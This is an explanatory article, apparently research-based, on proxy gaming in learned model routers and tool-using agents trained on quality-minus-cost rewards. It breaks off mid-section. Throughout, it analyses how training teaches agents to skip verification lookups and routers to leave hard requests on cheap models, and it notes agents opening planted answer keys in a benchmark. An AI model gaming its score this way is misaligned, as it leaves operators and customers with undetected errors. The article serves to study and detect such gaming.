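# Detecting proxy gaming in learned model routing and tool use with held-out evaluation

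## Learned routers, tool-using agents and the scores they are trained on

A learned router is a trained component that chooses which AI model handles a request, or how much reasoning effort the request gets. A tool-using agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call other software, for example to search a database or run a program. Both decide how much work goes into a request before the system answers or acts, and users rarely see that decision. Developers can write rules for it by hand, but many now train a system to make it, using a score that rises with good results and falls with money or time spent.

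No training score covers everything an operator cares about. Suppose the score penalizes a confirmation step but misses some of the harm the step prevents. Training can then teach the system to skip the step, which raises the score but makes the service worse. This is a form of proxy gaming. An operator cannot detect it from the training score alone, and needs a separate measurement that training could not influence.

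### Why operators route and why agents call tools

Operators route because models differ far more in price than in quality on ordinary requests. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an invented price list that falls within the range of rates in September 2026. A frontier model costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and a small model costs $0.20 and $1.20. At these prices, a request with 600 tokens in and 400 out costs 1.5 cents on the frontier model, 25 times the 0.06 cents it costs on the small one. If a router sends 5% of such requests to the frontier model and the rest to the small one, the average request costs 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.132 cents, about one-eleventh of the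 cost of sending everything to the frontier model.

Real savings are smaller than the share of requests sent to the cheap model suggests, because the hard requests that go to the expensive model are often long. In one calculation by Elbakoury and colleagues, a router escalates only 2% of traffic, which looks like a seventeenfold saving, but each escalated request uses a hundred times as many tokens as the others, so the saving shrinks to a factor of about 1.5. They report that published routers claim savings of roughly two- to fivefold. Savings of that size are still a good reason to buy a router, and in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial ones, some from general platforms such as OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and others from firms that specialise in routing.

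A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and surrounding software executes, returning the result to the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, say that agents call tools to acquire information and to carry out operations. For example, looking up an order acquires information, while cancelling it carries out an operation. Apart from any fee, each call makes the agent wait for the result, and because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input, there may be a charge for reading that result again at every later step. Developers therefore have good reason to train agents to make fewer calls.

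Some calls are checks, which are steps that can reveal or prevent an error before anyone uses the result. Examples include a lookup, a test run, a confirmation from the customer, and a call to a stronger model. Routers and agents belong in one discussion because a call to a stronger model is also a check. A router that keeps a doubtful request on the small model has skipped a check, just like an agent that issues a refund without opening the order.

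### How routers decide

The simplest router is a one-shot predictor, which reads the request, estimates how well each available model would do, and picks one. This is difficult because the router has to estimate every model's performance before seeing any answers, as *LatentRouter* (2026), a router for questions about images, shows. Developers usually get the training data by running all the candidate models on benchmark questions and recording which ones answered correctly and at what cost. Some instead use human votes between pairs of answers.

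A cascade gives each request to a cheap model first, inspects the answer, and then either accepts it or escalates to a stronger model. That choice depends on the inspection, and designs differ a good deal in how they do it. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes FrugalGPT, which uses a small trained model to score each answer's reliability, AutoMix, in which the cheap model verifies its own answer, and a cascade for programming that runs tests the cheap model wrote for itself. In the last two, a model that misread the task may well misjudge its answer too. The survey also reports experiments in which the confidence that models stated in words poorly matched the correctness of their answers.

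In the most flexible design, the router is itself a language model, and the other models are its tools. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a fairly small model that can answer a request directly or call one or more of a dozen external models. *Router-R1* (2025) describes a similar coordinator that consults a pool of models over several rounds. There is little difference between such a router and an agent. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the connection by treating all routing as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the router either sends the request to a model or stops and returns what it has. A one-shot router stops after the first dispatch. The same description fits an agent that calls tools instead of models and must decide whether it has looked at enough before it acts.

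### The score: measured quality minus a charge for cost

Feng and colleagues also write down the objective that most of these systems share in one form or another. Training looks for the behaviour that gives the highest average value of

measured quality − λ × cost

Measured quality is any grade the developer can compute, such as the share of exact matches with an answer key or a rating from another language model. Cost is the total for every call made along the way, in money or tokens. The developer sets λ (lambda), the exchange rate between the two. Suppose a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and λ is 10 per dollar. At the invented prices above, the frontier model costs 1.44 cents more per request, which lowers the score by 0.144. Escalation therefore raises the score only where the frontier model increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 14.4 percentage points.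 With λ at 1, the threshold falls to 1.44 points.

One-shot routers apply the formula to predictions, choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost. Wang and colleagues think developers probably judge commercial routers against this objective, even if the router uses a different rule internally. Variants still combine accuracy and cost. For example, xRouter's objective gives no reward for a failed attempt, however little it cost.

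Routers and agents that act over several steps often learn by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of documentation for learners, gives the key idea as pushing up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return, where return means total reward, and pushing down the others. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the adjustment as a product:

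change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | situation)

π(action | situation) is the probability that the system takes that action in that situation. The term with ∇ gives the direction to move the system's parameters to make the action more likely, and Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In practice, Ψ is usually the reward relative to some average, so a positive value means the action did better than the system's other attempts.

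Suppose a router tries the same request eight times during training, four times with the small model and four with the frontier model, and λ is again 10 per dollar. If all eight answers are correct, the small model's attempts score 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 and the frontier model's score 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The average is 0.922, so Ψ is +0.072 for the small model and −0.072 for the frontier model, and the router shifts towards the small model. If the small model instead gets the request wrong every time, its attempts score −0.006, the average falls to 0.422, and Ψ is −0.428 for the small model and +0.428 for the frontier model. The router then learns to send requests like this one to the frontier model, and because Ψ is larger, it learns this faster than it learned to use the small model in the first case.

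The method works if the grade is right, but the adjustment depends only on the grade and the charge. If the grader marks a wrong answer from the small model as correct, the router shifts towards the small model exactly as it did in the first case. Routers that learn from tables of past results, without reinforcement, have the same problem because their training signals are also proxies for quality minus cost, as Feng and colleagues find.

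### Target, proxy objective and proxy gaming

The target is what the operator wants from the system, including outcomes that training does not score. The proxy objective is the score that training uses in its place. In the systems covered here, this score is nearly always measured quality minus a penalty for cost or time. Proxy gaming is behaviour that raises the proxy score without improving the target, or while making it worse.

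*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases from machine learning, describes a system that correctly optimises a simplified measure of success which its designers later recognise as a poor one. This is proxy gaming, which much of the literature calls "reward hacking", and it does not require the system to scheme. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, use "proxy gaming" for the general problem, but their benchmark tests something narrower, whether agents break the expectation of honest work that comes with an assignment, for instance by opening a planted answer key. An agent that stops looking up records because lookups cost money and rarely change its grade has not cheated in that sense, but it can still do a lot of damage.

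Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still goes unrewarded. Whether leaving something out makes a score hackable therefore depends on how much the omitted part is worth relative to the parts the score counts.

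Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a system may choose among all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, only trivial proxies are safe in this sense. Either the proxy or the true reward must be constant, or the two must rank all behaviours alike. For any other proxy, there is some pair of behaviours in which the worse one scores higher. Whether training moves from the better one to the worse one is an empirical question, and Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately imperfect rewards in which this happened in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) helps explain why a developer may not anticipate it. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward for the behaviour of some starting system, and optimising that score can break the correlation. A developer who checks the score against real outcomes before training therefore learns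 little about how the two will relate afterwards.

Dropping a check can be a legitimate saving rather than gaming. Operators want low bills as well as correct results, so cost is part of the target too. If a lookup repeats what the customer's message already established, dropping it saves money without changing the results. This improves the target, as the cost charge is meant to do. Yang and colleagues similarly count an agent as efficient only if it preserves acceptable task quality. An operator cannot tell from a falling number of tool calls alone whether the agent is gaming the score or making legitimate savings.

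A held-out target evaluation can distinguish real improvement from proxy gaming. It tests the target using cases, graders and results that play no part in training or in choosing between versions of the system. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives a clear example from programming. A model trains against one set of tests, while a second "gold" set, unavailable during training, measures whether the code does what was intended. A solution counts as a hack when it scores above a threshold on the training tests and below a threshold on the gold tests.

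This requires more than the usual held-out test set, where new cases are graded with the same metrics as the training cases. Feng and colleagues, for example, split their benchmark questions into training and test sets and grade both the same way. That is sensible for comparing routers, but a router that exploits a blind spot in the metrics will score well on both sets. *RouteJudge* (2026) makes the related complaint that routing benchmarks generally reward picking the model that the benchmark ranks highest, which may not be the one users would prefer once quality, cost and waiting time all count.

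### An agent that changes customer accounts

The running example uses round, invented numbers. A company runs an agent that changes customer accounts by updating addresses, switching plans or canceling subscriptions. The agent can look up the customer's record before it acts, and each lookup takes a little time and money.

The lookup can change the outcome on only 10% of requests, perhaps because two accounts share a name or because a contract has a notice period that the customer forgot to mention. These requests are the check-relevant slice. Within the slice, 4% of actions would be wrong without the lookup, and the lookup catches 90% of those errors. Out of 100,000 requests, 10,000 fall in the slice, and the agent would get 400 of them wrong without lookups. Lookups prevent 360 of those errors, leaving 40.

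| What the agent does | Lookups per 100,000 requests | Wrong actions | Error rate in the slice | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always looks up | 100,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Looks up only in the slice | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Never looks up | 0 | 400 | 4% | 0.4% |

(The table counts only errors that the lookup bears on.)

Going from the first row to the second removes 90% of lookups and harms nobody, so it is a legitimate saving. Going from the second row to the third saves another 10,000 lookups but adds 360 wrong account changes. If those errors cost the company more than the lookups did, and the training score still rises, that step is proxy gaming. An operator could decide that the errors cost little enough to accept, but that is a judgement about the target that somebody has to make deliberately.

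The second row also applies only if the agent can recognise the slice, which it may not be able to do. Elbakoury and colleagues work through the equivalent problem for a router, in which the small model is right 90% of the time, the frontier model is right 99% of the time, and nothing in a request indicates whether the small model will get it wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, the router must send about 89% of traffic to the frontier model, which removes almost all of the saving. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell a shared name from a unique one without opening the record must open every record or accept the errors.

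When the lookups stop altogether, overall accuracy in the example falls from 99.96% to 99.6%. On a dashboard, that drop of about a third of a percentage point is easy to mistake for noise, even though errors in the slice have risen tenfold. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more severe example, in which a cheap model exactly meets a target of "99% of frontier quality" by answering 99% of all requests correctly. All of its errors are on one type of question about medication interactions, and it gets every question of that type wrong.

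## Why a cost or speed reward teaches a system to skip a check

A trained system keeps a check if the check raises its score by more than the penalty for the time or money the check uses. The operator also bears errors that the score doesn't measure, so the system can learn to skip a check that the operator would be better off keeping.

### The condition for skipping

The calculation needs five quantities:

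- p, the error rate without the check
- d, the share of those errors that the check catches
- L, the loss from one error
- m, the measured share, which is the fraction of the errors the check would prevent that the training score would notice
- k, the charge that the score makes for performing the check

On average the check prevents p × d errors per request, which saves the operator p × d × L. The score credits the check with only a fraction m of that saving, so training favours skipping when

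k > m × p × d × L

If k is also what the check really costs, the target favours the check whenever

k < p × d × L

When k is between m × p × d × L and p × d × L, training removes a check that the operator would want to keep.

For the agent that changes customer accounts, suppose a wrong change counts as a loss of 1 and the lookup charge k is 0.01, which corresponds to a tenth of a cent per lookup at λ = 10 per dollar. In the check-relevant slice, the lookup is worth 0.04 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.036 per request, more than three times its charge. Training still removes it if m falls below 0.01 / 0.036, or about 0.28. Suppose the grader notices one wrong change in five, so m = 0.2. Over 100,000 requests, the 10,000 lookups in the slice add 100 in charges and prevent 360 errors, but the grader would have noticed only 72 of those errors. An agent that drops the lookups therefore raises its total score by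 28 and leaves the company 260 worse off.

The same arithmetic applies to routers. If the grader misses half of the errors that escalation would prevent, the earlier threshold for using the frontier model doubles from 14.4 to 28.8 percentage points.

All this assumes that the agent can recognise the slice. Suppose it can only narrow the candidates to 19,000 requests, which include all 10,000 in the slice. The lookups now cost 190 and still prevent 360 errors, so they are still worth making, but training keeps them only if m exceeds 190/360, or about 0.53. An agent that cannot narrow the candidates at all needs 100,000 lookups, which cost 1,000, to prevent the same 360 errors, so the target also favours skipping and dropping every lookup is a legitimate saving.

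### What moves the threshold

Some developers pay the reward only on success, as in xRouter. Let q be the measured success rate without the check, and let L be 1. If the charge applies only to successful attempts, skipping earns q and checking earns (q + m × p × d) × (1 − k). Skipping then wins when

k > m × p × d / (q + m × p × d)

On easy tasks, q is close to 1 and the condition is nearly the same as before, so the lookup's break-even measured share stays at about 0.28. If the system succeeds only 30% of the time, the break-even falls to about 0.08, because most attempts fail and are not penalized for the lookup. Applying the penalty only on success therefore protects checks on hard tasks but does almost nothing for routine account changes. Success means measured success, so a wrong change that the grader passes still earns the full reward.

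Errors that surface late lower m. A wrong address may go unnoticed until a letter comes back. If the developer computes the reward a day after the request, and only 20% of wrong changes have surfaced by then, m cannot exceed 0.2 even with a perfect grader. Reinforcement learning also commonly discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, an error that surfaces 128 steps later counts for less than 0.28 of its loss. Training would then drop the lookup even though every error eventually enters the score.

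The charge itself can be wrong. This is a common risk with speed rewards, because a score that charges for every second as if a customer were waiting will overcharge an agent that works through a queue overnight. If a lookup really costs 0.01 but the charge k is 0.05, training removes the lookup even when the score catches every error (m = 1), and each skipped lookup in the slice loses the company 0.026. Only the ratio of k to m affects training, so doubling the charge has the same effect as missing half of the errors.

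### How training removes the check

Training makes many small adjustments that push the system towards skipping the check, without computing these inequalities. Some common methods push it that way even when the inequality favours the check.

One such method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the system attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, give the usual formula:

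advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage serves as Ψ in the update described earlier. Suppose the agent attempts a request from the slice eight times, looking up the record in six attempts and skipping the lookup in two. As on most requests, the lookup doesn't affect the outcome, and all eight attempts end in the right change. Attempts with a lookup score 0.99 and attempts without one score 1, so the mean is 0.9925. Without the division, the advantage is 0.0075 for each attempt that skips the lookup and −0.0025 for each that includes it, so training makes skipping slightly more likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect for long answers. When 15 of 16 attempts are correct, a length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage just because it is longer than average.

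Skipping the lookup causes a wrong change on a few requests. If the grader detects the error, both skips score 0, which is 0.7425 below the group mean, so that group offsets 99 groups in which skipping was harmless. Training therefore preserves the lookup if the grader detects such an error in more than one group in a hundred. These errors occur on 3.6% of requests in the slice, so the measured share must again exceed about 0.28.

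This balance depends on the sizes of the differences, and dividing by the standard deviation removes them. The standard deviation is 0.0043 in the harmless group and 0.43 in the harmful group, so each skip has an advantage of +1.73 in the first and −1.73 in the second, and a harmless skip counts as much as a damaging one. If the agent cannot tell the two kinds of request apart beforehand, 96.4% of the groups reinforce skipping and at most 3.6% discourage it, so training removes the lookup even with a perfect grader. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

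*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows that as a system improves, its few remaining failures receive ever larger negative advantages. A single failure among eight attempts gets about −2.6. This counteracts the incentive to skip the check only when the grader detects the failure, and in this example failures are too rare for it to outweigh that incentive. In real groups, the reward can also vary for other reasons, such as a grade for tone, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect of a small cost or speed penalty.

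As the agent skips the lookup more often, training produces less evidence in favour of it. Once the agent looks up the record in only 1% of attempts, 7.7% of groups of eight contain a lookup, and about one group in 360 contains a lookup that mattered. When a lookup would have mattered but no attempt in the group makes one, all eight attempts make the same mistake and receive the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. Kang and colleagues make the general point that how often a system uses a tool limits how much it can learn about using the tool correctly. Their models could answer with or without tools, and they called a tool in 20% to 35% of attempts throughout training.

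Fixing the score later may not bring the lookup back quickly. In the softmax policy gradient, a standard method that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses, the update to an action is proportional to the action's current probability. With two options, the update to the lookup is x(1 − x) times its lead in score, where x is the probability of looking up. At x = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the lookup trails by 0.0028, so the update towards skipping is 0.25 × 0.0028 = 0.0007. Suppose the developer fixes the grader, so that m is 1, after x has fallen to 0.01. The lookup now leads by 0.026, about nine times its earlier deficit, but the update towards looking up is only 0.0099 × 0.026 = 0.00026.

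*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) notes that this method eventually converges but can take exponentially long to leave a state in which nearly all the probability sits on an inferior action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that some other methods have a positive probability of never sampling the alternatives again, so they may never leave that state. As a remedy, *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) suggests drawing training attempts from a policy that takes every action often enough, which for the account agent would mean forcing a lookup in some attempts. These results concern small, idealised problems. In a large neural network, lookups on one kind of request may sustain lookups on others, so recovery could be faster than the theory suggests.

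### Effort moves to what the employer can measure

In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a closely related problem in human workers, who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Effort becomes more burdensome as the worker's total effort rises, so a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others.

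In one of their results, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. A job done without any care is worth nothing. The best contract in the model then contains no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all effort into speed, because an hour of care takes just as much effort and earns nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor still works up to the point where it stops being pleasant, and divides that effort as the homeowner wishes because the contractor has no preference between speed and care.

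A penalty for lookups resembles the bonus for speed, which suggests making the penalty small or dropping it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI rewards and says that weaker incentives on the measurable task may give better results overall. But the contractor result relies on a worker who does a fair amount unpaid and does what the employer wants when indifferent, and a training score doesn't instill either tendency. If the penalty and the measured share are both zero, the score is the same with or without the lookup, so chance and habits from earlier training determine what the agent does. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a video model's tool calls fall to almost nothing within seven training steps, although the reward contained no penalty for them.

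Other assumptions in the model apply only partly to an agent. The worker in the model chooses effort once, and pay is linear in measured performance, whereas an agent chooses at every step and normalised rewards are not linear. In the model, doing one task can also make another easier. If opening the record fills in a form that the agent would otherwise complete by hand, a speed reward encourages the lookup.

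In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economic model to AI agents. They conclude that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any dimension of quality that its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that tools make this worse, because tools can fail individually and in pairs. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and twenty give at least 210, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share. This count doesn't reflect how much harm each dimension can do. Their model also treats effort as continuous, so any gap in measurement reduces it, whereas a lookup is a yes-or-no choice. Even with incomplete grading, an agent will still do the lookup as long as m stays above the threshold and training preserves the sizes of the rewards.

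### Why optimisation first helps and then hurts

With m at 0.2, the account agent's training score is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because an agent scores higher for never looking up records than for looking them up in the slice, while the company prefers the opposite. Raising m to 0.5 fixes that ranking but leaves others reversed. For example, the agent that looks up 19,000 records saves the company 170 but still scores 10 lower than an agent that looks up none.

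The paper's result that only trivial proxies are safe still holds among behaviours that score close to the best possible on the proxy. It does not hold for a finite list of behaviours, where some non-trivial safe proxy always exists. That exception may help a developer whose router picks among a few fixed rules, but it does not cover a trained agent, whose probabilities vary continuously. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Such a reward is a poor match for a grade given to a whole conversation.

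*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes each behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. If these frequencies serve as coordinates, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. A reward is then a direction, and a behaviour scores higher the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy raises both at first. Eventually the path reaches a face, for instance because some frequency has fallen to zero, and has to turn to follow that face. The new direction may lower the true reward.

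For example, suppose the account agent's requests come in ten equally common types, one of which is the slice. Let m be 0.2, and let the agent start by looking up every record. Dropping a needless lookup raises the training score by 0.01, while dropping a lookup in the slice raises it by 0.0028. The steepest path therefore removes 28 lookups in the slice for every 100 in each of the other types. Once the needless lookups are gone, the agent can raise its score further only by dropping more lookups in the slice.

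| Stage | Lookups | Wrong changes | Cost according to the training score | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 40 | 1,008 | 1,040 |
| Needless lookups gone | 7,200 | 141 | 100 | 213 |
| All lookups gone | 0 | 400 | 80 | 400 |

(Costs are in units of one wrong change, and the training score counts one wrong change in five.)

The company ends up better off than at the start, so a comparison of the first and last versions would miss the loss in the second half of training. Whether the proxy counts as hackable also depends on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, under which a proxy is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some reference behaviour. By that definition, the proxy in the table is hackable if the reference is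 an agent that looks up records only in the slice, at a cost of 140, but not if the reference is an agent that looks up everything.

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how likely a commercial agent is to show the same drop.

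They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. It prevented the drop in every experiment but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and if that limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. One way to estimate the angle is to evaluate the true reward directly, for example with expert judgement. The rule also needs the frequencies of all actions in all situations, which would take a lot of work to estimate for an agent whose situations are whole conversations.

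### Why tuning λ is not enough

According to the inequality, a lower charge λ would solve the problem for a single check whose measured share m is known and above zero. For example, if m is 0.2 and a lookup's actual cost is 0.01, a charge of 0.002 makes training favour the lookup exactly when the target does.

But one λ sets the charge for every check, and the measured share m differs between checks. Suppose the agent can also ask a second model to proofread its replies, at the same real cost of 0.01. Proofreading prevents errors worth 0.008 per request, and the grader detects all of them, so the agent ought to drop it. The trained agent keeps proofreading if the charge is below 0.008 and keeps the lookup if the charge is below 0.0072. No common charge makes it keep the lookup and drop proofreading, and a charge of 0.0075 makes it keep proofreading and drop the lookup. Separate charges could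 fix this, but the developer would have to know m for each check. Estimating m requires a measurement from outside the score, because the developer has to find the errors that the score misses.

Normalisation can also weaken the adjustment. *APR* (2026), which studies penalties for redundant reasoning, explains that when every attempt in a group is correct, changing the size of the penalty may have little effect because the division in normalisation cancels the change. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by leaving such groups out.

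When m is zero, no tuning can preserve the check, because the condition for skipping becomes k > 0 and any positive charge removes the check, however valuable the check is. In a simulator, m can easily be zero. If the simulated company has no two customers with the same name, for example, training can never record that the agent cancelled the wrong person's subscription. Setting λ to zero only makes the score the same with or without the lookup. To protect the lookup, the developer must change what the score rewards or take the decision away from the trained agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that firms use constraints in place of incentives when they find it hard to assess an employee's performance. For the account agent, the constraint could be a fixed rule that opens the customer's record before every cancellation.

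## Shortcuts learned by model routers

A router may keep a request on the cheap model because it has learned to game its score, because it cannot predict which requests need a stronger model, or because the stronger model is not worth its price. These causes can produce identical routing decisions but need different fixes. The evidence that routers' shortcuts raise the training score is much stronger than the evidence that they fail to meet the intended goal, so few cases clearly count as proxy gaming.

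### Two rewards and what they leave out

Qian and colleagues train xRouter with this reward:

success × (K − λ × cost)

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is a fixed bonus. Cost affects the reward only when the answer is correct, so the reward does not discourage expensive failures. K must exceed the largest possible charge, because otherwise some correct answers would score below zero, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

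*Router-R1* adds its terms together instead:

format + (1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness

The format term is 0 if the output has the required structure and −1 if it does not, in which case the other two terms add nothing. Correctness is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Cheapness runs from 0 for the most expensive calls to 1 for the cheapest, and the developer chooses its weight, α. Correctly structured wrong answers also get credit for cheapness, so the cheapest wrong answer scores α, while the most expensive right answer scores 1 − α. If α is above 0.5, the wrong answer scores higher.

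More generally, suppose an extra call raises the chance of a correct answer by g and lowers cheapness by c. The call pays only if

g > c × α / (1 − α)

The gain must exceed 1.5c at α = 0.6 and 9c at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, a call that uses more than a ninth of the cheapness scale lowers the reward even if it turns a certain error into a certain success. Results on four sets of factual questions show the practical effect.

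| Router | Exact matches | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| α = 0.6 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| α = 0.7 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| α = 0.9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
| Always consult the largest model | 30.1% | 19.5 |

(Simple averages over the four sets. Cost is in units that combine a model's price with the number of tokens it writes.)

Between α = 0.6 and α = 0.7, spending falls by about three quarters and accuracy by almost 12 points. At 0.7 and 0.8, the trained router is both less accurate and more expensive than a system that always consults the largest model, so it probably has not learned the behaviour that would maximise its own reward. The developer can see all of this, because the loss appears in the same accuracy that training measures. The main results in *Router-R1* come from a router with α = 0, whose reward did not penalise cost.

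The cheapness scale also changes during training because the training program compares each cost with the 1,000 most recent ones. As the router shifts to cheaper models, the expensive end of the scale falls. A mid-priced call that once earned a middling score can then score close to 0, so the effective penalty for cost can rise even though α stays fixed.

Exact matching scores only the router's final answer, so it does not measure whether the answer follows from the evidence, which an operator may also want. In one sample transcript, the router is asked which of two films had the director who died earlier. It finds a death date of October 2017 for the first director and August 2018 for the second, and concludes, contrary to these dates, that the second died earlier. Its answer happens to match the reference, so the attempt earns full marks for correctness.

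Raising the charge can also lower accuracy when the reward does not favor it. Qian and colleagues trained three versions of xRouter with increasing λ. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the version with the highest λ answered 42% of questions correctly, against 68% for the middle version, and cost only 10% less per question. If correct answers cost about as much as the others, that trade raises the reward only when the charge exceeds about 86% of the bonus K. The drop in accuracy therefore looks more like a failure of training than a shortcut that increased the reward. Qian and colleagues also found that a higher λ did not always reduce spending.

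xRouter also did not learn the more elaborate strategies that Qian and colleagues had hoped for, such as switching models after seeing an intermediate result. It settled into picking a model and formatting the response, which they attribute to too little exploration in training. By contrast, *Router-R1* reports that its router, when penalized for cost, learned to query small models first and escalate when they could not answer.

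### Why the hardest requests stay on the cheap model

Wang and colleagues found that routers rarely reserve the strong model for the hardest requests, a pattern they call difficulty blindness. Their explanation uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. A model with ability a answers a request of difficulty d correctly with probability s(a − d), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. If a1 is the ability of the strong model and a2 that of the weak one, escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by

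gain = s(a1 − d) − s(a2 − d)

As d rises, both probabilities fall. The gain grows while the weak model's probability falls faster and shrinks once the strong model's falls faster. It peaks when d is midway between the abilities, at (a1 + a2) / 2, where both probabilities fall at the same rate because the slope of s is steepest at 0 and equally steep at equal distances on either side. Far above that point both models nearly always fail, and far below it both nearly always succeed, so the gain is small. The figures below use abilities of 2 and 0.

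| Difficulty | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

At difficulty 5, the strong model is seven times as likely as the cheap model to be right, but it gives only four more correct answers per hundred requests. With the threshold of 14.4 percentage points from the earlier price example, escalation is worth the price only between difficulties of about −1.6 and 3.6. A router with perfect predictions would send all requests outside that range, including the hardest ones, to the cheap model.

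This upper limit exists because the usual objective subtracts the price of a call even when the answer is wrong. Under xRouter's reward, a wrong answer earns zero regardless of price. With K = 1 and the same prices, a request of difficulty 5 earns on average 0.047 × 0.85 = 0.040 on the strong model and 0.007 × 0.994 = 0.007 on the weak one, so the router should escalate it. The strong model has the higher average reward on every request harder than about −1.6, with no upper limit. Escalating the hardest requests is expensive for the operator, because an extra correct answer costs about 35 cents at difficulty 5, compared with about 3 cents at difficulty 1.

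Wang and colleagues measured accuracy gains that fit the curve. They sorted requests by the share of 26 models that failed them, then escalated one fifth of the requests at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Escalating the second-hardest fifth raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than escalating the hardest fifth, with a margin of error of 3.0. The same pattern held on two of three public routing benchmarks. Some designers already route by the estimated gain. RouteLMT, a machine translation router described by Moslem and Kelleher, estimates how much the large model would improve on the small one.

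Leaving the hardest requests on the cheap model is therefore optimal under the usual objective. Whether it is also gaming depends on what the operator wants. Wang and colleagues believe users would prefer the stronger model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew about the substitution. They admit this is a judgement and make the corresponding change to their evaluation optional. Higher stakes would be a stronger reason to escalate. If a wrong answer at difficulty 5 harms the operator five times as much as an ordinary wrong answer, the 4-point gain is worth 20 points, which is above the threshold.

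### Commercial routers against a random choice

In late August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs sent 800 requests to six commercial routers in 14 settings. The requests came from 17 benchmarks in eight equally weighted categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. For each request, they recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model themselves and graded the answer, so that costs and grades were comparable across routers.

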